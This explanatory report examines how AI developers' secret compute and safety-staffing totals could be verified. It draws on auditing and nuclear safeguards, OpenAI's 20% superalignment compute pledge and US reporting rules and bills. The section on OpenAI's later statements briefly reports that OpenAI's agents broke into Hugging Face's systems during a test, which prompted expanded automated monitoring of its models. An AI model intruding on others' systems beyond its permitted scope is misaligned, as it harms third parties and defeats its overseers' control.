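# Checking AI developers' compute and staffing totals when the figures are not made public

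## What the totals are, why they are secret and what checking them means

The companies that build the most capable AI models train and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips. They rarely publish how many chips they use, how they divide them between products and research, or how many of their staff work on safety. But laws, company promises and proposals to slow AI development have begun to depend on these totals. There are several ways to check a total without revealing it to outsiders. Auditors and nuclear inspectors worked out many of the ideas before anyone applied them to AI.

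### The figures at issue

"Compute" is the field's general word for computing power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute used for a model to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance to the car's speed. The amount of compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and chip performance in FLOP per second.

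Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips a developer has is a poor measure of its computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates the fleets of the largest developers from public evidence, converts every chip into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

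H100-equivalents measure the size of a fleet at one moment, and chip-hours measure its use over time. A fleet of 100,000 H100s that runs through a 90-day quarter supplies 216 million chip-hours. At the H100's theoretical maximum of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the fleet would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Real fleets fall short of this because chips break down, wait for data or stand idle. A chip count therefore shows only the most work a developer could have done in the quarter.

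It is harder to decide which chips belong in the total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A register of owned chips would therefore show almost nothing for either company. It would overstate Google DeepMind's total, because its parent company owns a very large number of chips and rents many of them to other firms.

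It is not always clear which compute a developer has "used". Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and it is debatable whose compute that is. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the choice may change a developer's total by around 10 to 25%. Anthropic pays for those chips and books all the revenue from them, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for them and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch follows each company's own accounting, which is sensible but means the two totals do not cover quite the same thing.

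FLOP figures for a single model raise a similar problem. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied dataset. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that developers should count everything they expend in making a model, including abandoned branches, because they could otherwise shift compute into whatever activities are exempt. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, they had improved V3 by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million did not include the cost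 of training R1. The figure could be accurate for what it covers and still leave out part of what it took to make the model.

Developers also divide their compute among serving customers (called inference), research and training new models, and some of the research is safety work. A safety share is one total divided by another, so checking it requires checking both. The safety total is harder to define. Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but they concede that no clear line separates it from work that also makes a model more capable. They propose that developers justify each exemption in writing, so that an auditor could examine the reasons.

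Staff totals can be given as headcount, which is the number of people, or as full-time equivalents, which measure working time. Two people on half-time contracts make a headcount of two and one full-time equivalent. The two figures can differ widely where researchers do safety work alongside other projects. If 50 researchers each spend one day in five on safety, their employer can truthfully report 50 people or 10 full-time equivalents. Compute accounts will not supply the missing staffing detail, since Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development.

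### Why people want the figures and why developers keep them back

Lawmakers want FLOP figures because some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. If a company pledges a fixed share of its compute to safety research, outsiders can judge the pledge only if somebody sees both the company's total compute and the amount used for safety research.

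Proposals to slow AI research depend more on how companies divide their compute than on how much they have. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider what governments should do if AI systems begin to automate AI research. They are not certain that the benefits of "pacing" this work would outweigh the harm. If pacing became necessary, they would have governments set thresholds for severe risk and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. To pay a company for moving resources, or penalise it for not doing so, a government needs to know how the company divided them before and after.

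Developers have commercial reasons to keep their compute totals secret. Chip-hours have a going rate, so a compute total can be converted into a cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. It divides a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year, based on press reports, by that price and by the 8,760 hours in a year to estimate a fleet of about 209,000 H100-equivalents. A rival that knew the true chip count could reverse the calculation to work out Anthropic's spending. That spending also matters to investors. According to the press figures that Epoch cites, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

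In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of what it claimed for itself. Reported cloud spending suggests a much lower ratio, around 42%. Epoch lists several innocent explanations for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, and treats the memo as possibly biased.

Secrecy also protects information related to the totals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, at a time when both may be heading for very large share sales. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions with evaluators,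 and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that governments may want secrecy because they fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems once they know enough about them.

Companies have disclosed some figures about their computing capacity. OpenAI has published its year-end capacity in gigawatts, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, gave the capacity of its two main sites in its stock-market filing. Neither figure shows how the company divides its chips between uses.

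### Correct and complete

Verifying a figure that a developer has reported means comparing it with evidence that the developer could not simply have made up to match. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify today or in the near future. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists the verification of compute workloads, meaning what the chips are doing, among the unsolved technical problems. The two positions are compatible if counting chips is easier than establishing how they are used, which it probably is.

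Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips. A verifier draws 1,000 entries at random from the developer's list, visits the data centres and finds the right chip in the right place every time. Checking all 100,000 entries would give the same result. But the developer also rents 20,000 chips from a cloud company and has left them off the list, so the true total is 120,000 and the declared total is a sixth too low.

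The declaration in this example is correct, because every entry matches a real chip, but it leaves out some chips, so it is not complete. A larger sample would not reveal the missing chips, since a sample drawn from the list can only include chips on the list. To find them, the verifier has to start from another source, such as the cloud company's invoices or a data centre's electricity use, and compare it with the declaration.

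The omission also distorts shares. If 10,000 of the developer's chips are used for safety work, its declared safety share is 10% but its true share is 8.3%. An omission of this size doesn't necessarily mean the developer lied, because it falls within the range that Epoch gives for honest disagreement about chips in other companies' data centres.

Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that confirming what a state declares is different from detecting what it leaves out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its brochure *IAEA Safeguards* (2024) compares part of this work to a bank audit. An inspector checks a facility's books against what the state has reported, then confirms that the material is there. This had worked well for declared material. But in 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running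 a secret weapons programme, partly hidden within its declared one, and the agency concluded that it was poorly equipped to detect what a state had not declared. From 1997 it offered states an additional agreement that gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a site and lets them take environmental samples beyond declared locations.

The agency now words its findings according to what it could look for. For some states it concludes that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities, and for others only that "declared nuclear material" did. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both the standard agreement and the additional one in force that year. The agency reached the wider conclusion for 75 of them and the narrower one for 61, where it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared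 material. Establishing that a declaration is complete is slow even with unusual rights of access, and sometimes the attempt fails. According to an earlier IAEA account, North Korea's co-operation eroded as inconsistencies surfaced, and the agency could not conclude whether the country's first declaration was complete.

### Assurance and attestation

When a company wants outsiders to trust a figure they cannot inspect, it usually hires an auditor. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers audits of subjects other than past financial results, which could include a count of chips or staff. The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example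 that the developer's statement of its chip-hours is fairly made. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is weaker, typically that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to the people relying on it.

Both levels are still in use, and IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) confirms that the board's newer standard for sustainability reports provides for each. A reader told only that an auditor "assured" a compute total therefore can't tell which level the developer paid for. Accountants also carry out agreed-upon procedures, a fixed list of checks with no overall opinion, but the IAASB does not class these as assurance.

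Under ISAE 3000 a misstatement can be an omission, so an auditor must consider whether the total should have included the 20,000 rented chips. That depends on the criteria, the written rules for what the total should contain. The declaration of 100,000 is misstated if the criteria cover all chips the developer uses, but if they cover only the chips it owns, the declaration is accurate and the auditor can sign it.

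The word "attestation" has two meanings in this field. An auditor's attestation is a signed professional opinion on a statement that someone else, usually the company, has prepared. It is backed by a person who could lose their licence. Hardware attestation is a cryptographically signed report that a chip or server produces about its own identity or state, such as which software it has loaded. Its reliability depends on a secret key inside the device and how well the manufacturer protects that key. A valid hardware report is strong evidence about one machine, but it provides no evidence about machines that were not checked.

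### Who sees the figure

A developer that keeps a figure from the public can still disclose it to a smaller audience. It can report the figure in confidence to a regulator that is forbidden by law to publish it, or open its records to an auditor, who publishes an opinion but keeps the evidence private. The figure can also go to a cleared audience, which is a small group with permission to see secret figures under a security clearance, a contract or a court order.

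In the narrowest arrangement, no human inspector sees the underlying records. Harack describes methods that let a company run agreed code on its private data and show an outsider only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Both sides can read the code beforehand and, unlike a human inspector, it can be written to retain none of the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each side kept its own data private. Harack thinks the current technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

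How strong a checking arrangement is depends on who sees the figure, what they compare it with, what happens if it is false, and what the public learns.

Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's fleet shows what outsiders can learn without special access. OpenAI published its capacity for the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts, but outsiders can't see the chip count behind it. Epoch converts the power into 1.74 million H100-equivalents and compares this with a separate estimate from reported cloud spending, which gives 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, but for the end of 2024 the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. If OpenAI's figure were false, Epoch could revise its estimate but could not demand records or fine anyone. The public gets a 90% confidence range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, which is too wide to show whether a sixth of the total is missing. The estimate also doesn't divide the compute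 between customers, research and safety.

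## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and several people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI said it was keeping its promise. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the share.

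### The promise and what became of it

OpenAI announced the plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead a new team called Superalignment. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. The company wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning "superintelligence" within four years.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. At the top of the post, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the new team. Further down, it said it was dedicating the same 20% "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and that it expected many teams to contribute. Early accounts left out some of this detail. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of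 OpenAI's compute", without mentioning a date. The South China Morning Post omitted "to date", so its readers could not tell whether OpenAI would acquire the compute over four years or use it over four years.

OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and between reviews researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, even though its total budget never came close to 20%. In December 2023 the team published a paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

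In November 2023 Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get compute after that, though another said the trouble had begun at the outset. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, saying it had moved them into its wider research arm. Holmes defended this change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason for scepticism. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

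There is fairly good evidence that the team was short of compute, but nobody has published the records that would show whether it was. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name but gave no figure. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Any such percentage depends on OpenAI's total compute, which the company has kept secret.

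In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking. They requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by answering yes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The senators had also left out the words "secured to date", so readers could easily think that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it had in 2024.

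Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committing at least 20% of its compute to safety efforts across the company. Windows Central reported this minimum as a maximum, "up to 20%", in *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*.

### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI does not appear to have published the safety share since then. In August 2026, it gave a different 20% figure, for the compute used to monitor its models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and OpenAI responded by expanding its automated monitoring of its most capable models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that monitoring every 100 chip-hours of inference took roughly 20 additional chip-hours.

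The Next Web, in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how much of its total compute it monitors. At 20%, monitoring takes up 2% of the total if the monitored inference takes up 10%, and 10% if it takes up half. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it was monitoring its frontier models in most of their uses inside and outside the company, so the amount may be large. It is doubtful whether any of this counts towards the 2023 pledge, because monitoring a running model reduces risk but is not research into aligning future ones.

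In the August post, OpenAI also said it was continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, but it gave no amount. When it gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent researchers, OpenAI argued that companies like itself were uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs a lot of compute. If that is right, the compute OpenAI uses for its own safety research matters much more than the grant.

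OpenAI probably has much of the data it would need to calculate the share of its compute that goes to safety research. In September 2026 it reported that its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. To produce these figures, OpenAI must have attributed compute to individuals. However, the figures cover only part of the compute researchers use and do not show what the work was for. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which it described on its *Safety* news page as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

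That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Their access includes models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to a company description quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to show how OpenAI divides its compute.

### What the wording allowed

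One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the Superalignment team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of the compute in the fourth. These methods give very different amounts of compute when a company is growing fast.

Suppose the fleet OpenAI had in July 2023 supplies 100 units of compute a year, and capacity triples every year. OpenAI then has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years of the promise, or 4,000 in total.

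| What OpenAI might have promised | Safety compute in each year | Share in third year | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all the compute it has each year | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 fleet, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2.2% | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's compute from that fleet, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

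If OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its July 2023 fleet and keeps that amount fixed, it keeps its promise every year. But if the whole fleet triples each year, safety's share falls from 20% to about 2.2% after two years (0.2/9) and 0.7% after three. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI's two methods of estimating OpenAI's fleet imply that it grew by a factor of about 3.2 or 4.5 during 2025.

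The Superalignment team existed only in the first year of the promise, when, according to the table, it would have needed 20% or, on the even spread, 5%. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% falls short of both, unless other teams made up the difference. But it is consistent with a promise to supply most of the compute in the final year. That year ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it has time to deliver.

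The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because a company can secure compute by signing a contract long before the chips are running. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed some of the company's recent deals, including at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia, $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. If OpenAI had made its promise just after the Nvidia deal, a fifth of that deal alone would have been 2 gigawatts, slightly more than the company's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

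OpenAI also changed the kind of work it was counting. In 2023 it pledged compute for aligning superintelligence and said this was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. In 2024 Altman and Kwon spoke of safety more generally. Suppose OpenAI spends 2% of its compute on aligning superintelligence and 8% on making current products safer. The share that counts would be 2% under the 2023 description and 10% under the 2024 one.

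### What a checkable promise has to state

The numerator of the promised share is the compute used for safety, which OpenAI would do best to count in H100-equivalent hours actually used. A team may leave part of its allocation idle, and counting chips would overstate the share of a team with older hardware. If a team has 3 of every 100 chips, and each of them does a third as much work as each of the others, the team has only about 1% of the compute.

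A promised fifth of compute can be a share of a fixed stock or of everything the company has during the period. A fixed stock requires a dated inventory that includes rented chips and states whether contracts for future chips count. The period needs a start, an end, and a minimum for each quarter or year, because without those minimums nobody can show before the last day that the company has broken its promise.

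OpenAI would also have to define what counts as safety before its researchers use the compute, and apply that definition to projects instead of teams. A count of one team's compute would stop whenever OpenAI reorganised, even if the researchers carried on with the same work elsewhere in the company. The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported.

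Finally, the promise should name someone who can inspect the records and is free to report that the company has missed its target. With all of these terms, OpenAI's pledge might have committed it to using at least 20% of its H100-equivalent hours, on owned and rented chips, for projects that met a published definition of alignment research. The commitment would have applied in every quarter from July 2023 to June 2027, and a named auditor would have reported the result. This is much more demanding than the promise OpenAI probably meant to make, but OpenAI could have promised 2% in the same form, and the auditor could have checked it just as easily.

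### The case for leaving it vague

OpenAI had some good reasons not to commit itself so precisely. In 2023 nobody knew how much compute alignment research would need, or when. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Most of the compute would therefore be needed late, and a small team might have wasted a fifth of the company's chips in its first year. Managers can also be tempted to meet a rigid quota by relabeling ordinary work as safety research.

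These are arguments for a flexible schedule, but OpenAI could still have defined one, with low minimums for the early years and higher ones later, and published its reasons for any changes. If Kahn's sources are right that managers kept turning down Superalignment's requests for more chips, a lack of demand does not explain what happened to the team.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Suppose OpenAI reported that it had used 20 million chip-hours for safety in a 90-day quarter, and that this was 5% of its compute. Anyone could calculate that its total was 400 million chip-hours, or about 185,000 chips running continuously. Rivals could then estimate its costs. OpenAI has since published its year-end capacity in gigawatts, so it has less reason to hide the size of its fleet than it did in 2023, but it may still want to keep secret how it divides the fleet between products and research.

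OpenAI could give its compute total and project records confidentially to an auditor, who would calculate the share used for safety research and publish only whether it had reached the promised 20%. Rivals could not work out from that result how many chips the company had.

Since the target is a minimum, OpenAI could appear to meet it by overstating its safety compute or understating its total compute. The auditor could test the safety figure by sampling the declared projects, but would need outside evidence, such as cloud companies' invoices, to find compute missing from the total. If OpenAI declared 80 million chip-hours of safety work out of 400 million, and invoices showed another 100 million for other work, the safety share would fall from 20% to 16%.

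The public could not repeat the calculation and would have to trust the auditor's judgement about individual projects. But OpenAI could publish the definition of safety research that the auditor applied without revealing its compute figures. Outsiders could then judge whether using a fifth of OpenAI's compute on research that fits that definition would be worthwhile.

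## Confidential reports to governments in the United States

A government can demand records that a developer could withhold from an auditor it hired. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required AI companies to report some of their computing power to the Commerce Department in confidence. Lawmakers have since passed or proposed other confidential reporting schemes, but these mostly concern dangers and accidents. A developer could apparently comply with them without telling anyone how much compute it has or how many people work on safety.

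### The 2023 order

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure US industry can supply the country's defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the duties in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company developing a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security had to report on its training, its safety tests and who held its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

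A model crossed the reporting threshold if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster crossed its threshold if fast networking connected its machines and their combined theoretical maximum exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,500 H100s at the 8-bit speed Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents. But Commerce did not state which number format to use, and an H100 is half as fast in 16-bit format, so the threshold would then be about 101,000 H100s. Commerce did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one.

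A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would take 29 days. Any company with a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model within about a month.

The cluster reports did not quite give a compute total. A company with ten sites of 40,000 H100s each, and no fast network between them, would not have had to report any of its 400,000 H100s. The duty to report also fell on whoever possessed the cluster, so for a developer that rents most of its chips, the figure would probably have come from its cloud companies. It would have shown the size of each site, but not which developer used it or for what.

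### What companies reported and whether anyone checked

On 26 January 2024 the bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Major developers and compute providers had submitted their first answers by the time the bureau proposed its rule that September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

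The rule would have required a company to email Commerce each quarter about any training run or new cluster above the thresholds, including any it planned for the next six months. Commerce would have replied with questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, so a small team could probably have read everything they sent.

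The rule required Commerce to ask about training, model weights, safety tests and other matters of safety or national security. It did not require questions about the location and computing power of clusters, although the order required companies to report both, so Commerce would have had to add those questions itself. The rule also did not require questions about staffing. A question about the number of safety researchers would not have been unusual, since the bureau asks about employment in most of its industry surveys.

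There is no public sign that Commerce checked any of the answers. Its notice describes the survey as a source of information and mentions neither site visits nor comparison with other evidence. Under the rule, officials would have returned "incomplete" filings for correction within 14 days. That procedure would have caught an unanswered question, but officials would have had no reason to suspect that a fully answered form left out a cluster.

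The scheme's stated purpose was to tell the Commerce Department how many US companies could develop these models and whether the defence industry could rely on them. Rough figures reported by the companies would have been enough for that, and checking them was not really part of the purpose.

Still, Commerce could have checked the two kinds of report against each other, because they would often have come from different companies. Suppose a cloud company reports a cluster of 100,000 H100s rented to one developer. At 40% of its maximum, the cluster performs about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day quarter, enough for six training runs at the threshold. If the developer reports no such runs, Commerce has a reason to ask how the chips were used. The developer might truthfully answer that they were serving customers, and Commerce would then need usage records to confirm it.

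The quarterly reports never began. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. The 2024 survey is the only time figures are known to have been collected.

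### Powers to inspect and a ban on publishing

Commerce had the legal means to check the figures. According to the Federal Register notice, section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require companies to keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this authority to Commerce, which could have used it to inspect a data centre or demand a cloud company's invoices. Such evidence would reveal if a developer had left 20,000 rented chips out of its declaration.

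Officials can use this power only where it is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act, which is about national defence. The Act expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support that defence. Commerce argued that AI belonged in such a study because makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using it. This is a fairly good justification for requesting a count of large clusters. It would be harder to justify demanding the share of compute that a company uses for safety research, though Commerce did argue that the military needs models to be reliable.

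The same section of the Act forbids officials to disclose confidential business information they collect, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Commerce said it would treat everything companies submitted under the rule as confidential. Developers could therefore report figures without showing them to rivals.

The ban also prevented outsiders from judging how well the scheme worked. They could not have told whether the Commerce Department had inspected every cluster or filed the answers without reading them. The department could probably have published some facts about its own work without breaking the ban, such as how many sites its staff had visited and how often they had found wrong figures.

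Trump's revocation ended the order but did not repeal the Act. A later president could ask for the same figures without a new AI law if Congress had kept the relevant powers in force. Most of those powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California and New York have since passed laws for developers of the most capable models, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national version. All three use training compute to decide which models they cover, but none clearly requires the totals that the 2023 order began to collect.

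| Measure | Compute total | Staffing total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and proposed 2024 rule | Only the computing power of each large cluster | Not among the listed topics |
| California's SB 53 | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not in its reporting or outside-verification duties | Not in its reporting or outside-verification duties |

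Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, large developers regularly send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. They also publish safety documents, from which they can remove trade secrets and other sensitive material. They must describe the kind of material they removed, give a reason and keep an unredacted copy.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under California's law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise. The law also gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The paper adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring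 outside audits, and California is to register auditors.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The wider legislative package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

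The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of California's approach. Large developers would send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They could redact their public documents for reasons similar to those California allows, but would have to keep the removed material for at least five years. They would also have to send the department an unredacted copy, so officials could see the removed material without requesting it.

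An unredacted copy lets an official judge whether the developer had a good reason for a redaction, but not whether the hidden figure is true. Suppose a developer publishes a safety plan but blacks out the statement that 12% of its compute goes to safety. Commerce can read the statement and agree that it is a trade secret. To check the 12%, it would need the developer's total compute and the records of its safety projects, which the developer does not have to include.

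The bill's coverage depends on totals that nobody has to report. The bill defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for later ones, the bill would cover the model, but the developer would conclude otherwise if it counted only the first run.

The strictest duties apply to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Spending on training and evaluation counts towards the $10 billion, but spending on serving customers apparently does not. A company that has spent $15 billion on AI could therefore stay below that threshold by attributing $6 billion of it to serving customers. Developers would have to register with the Department of Commerce, but they would only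 provide names, addresses, owners and contacts on the registration form, not their spending.

Outside verifiers or the Commerce Department might still see the figures. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by Commerce, to assess their handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months. The organization could demand any records "reasonably necessary" for that work. It could perhaps get compute records by arguing that it needed to check whether a safety team had enough compute, though the developer might dispute this. Commerce could also require additional information from developers after each assessment, possibly including compute totals.

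A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The bill specifically bans knowingly inaccurate statements in the reports that developers publish when they release a model, but the ban does not mention the confidential risk summaries. The general federal law against lying to the government would presumably apply to those summaries. The gap is odd because journalists and rivals can challenge public reports but not confidential ones.

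Some in the industry think the bill already asks for too much. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported objections to the auditing and data-sharing duties in the draft that preceded it. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and undergo independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

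### Public disclosure or government only

An earlier House bill called for public disclosure instead of confidential reports. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* describes the proposal by Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues to have the Federal Trade Commission set the disclosure rules. The lawmakers wanted developers to disclose details of the computing power used to train each model. This would have left out a developer's total computing power, because training one model is only part of what a company does with its chips.

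Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in August 2026, Fist and colleagues also generally prefer public disclosure to reports that only the government can read. They want companies to publish, among other things, how far they have automated their own AI research. They argue that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the industry's general technical trends, so publishing those trends would reveal little. Figures about a particular company's automation are more sensitive, but they think the public interest outweighs the commercial cost. They accept that some information, such as details of new breakthroughs, may be suitable only for the government.

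The first of these arguments applies only partly to compute. Rivals can probably estimate a developer's total fleet of chips about as well as Epoch AI can, but they would learn something about its plans if they knew how much compute went into its next model.

Fist and colleagues also oppose a legal duty to publish this information. They would require companies to publish only information about risk management and related matters, and would rely on company staff and industry bodies to press for the rest. They note that OpenAI published detailed information about its GPT-3 model as recently as 2020. But a company that publishes voluntarily can choose its own definitions, as OpenAI did with its 20% promise, and can stop when the numbers become embarrassing.

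In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations called for legally required, independent audits of AI companies. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments, and argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

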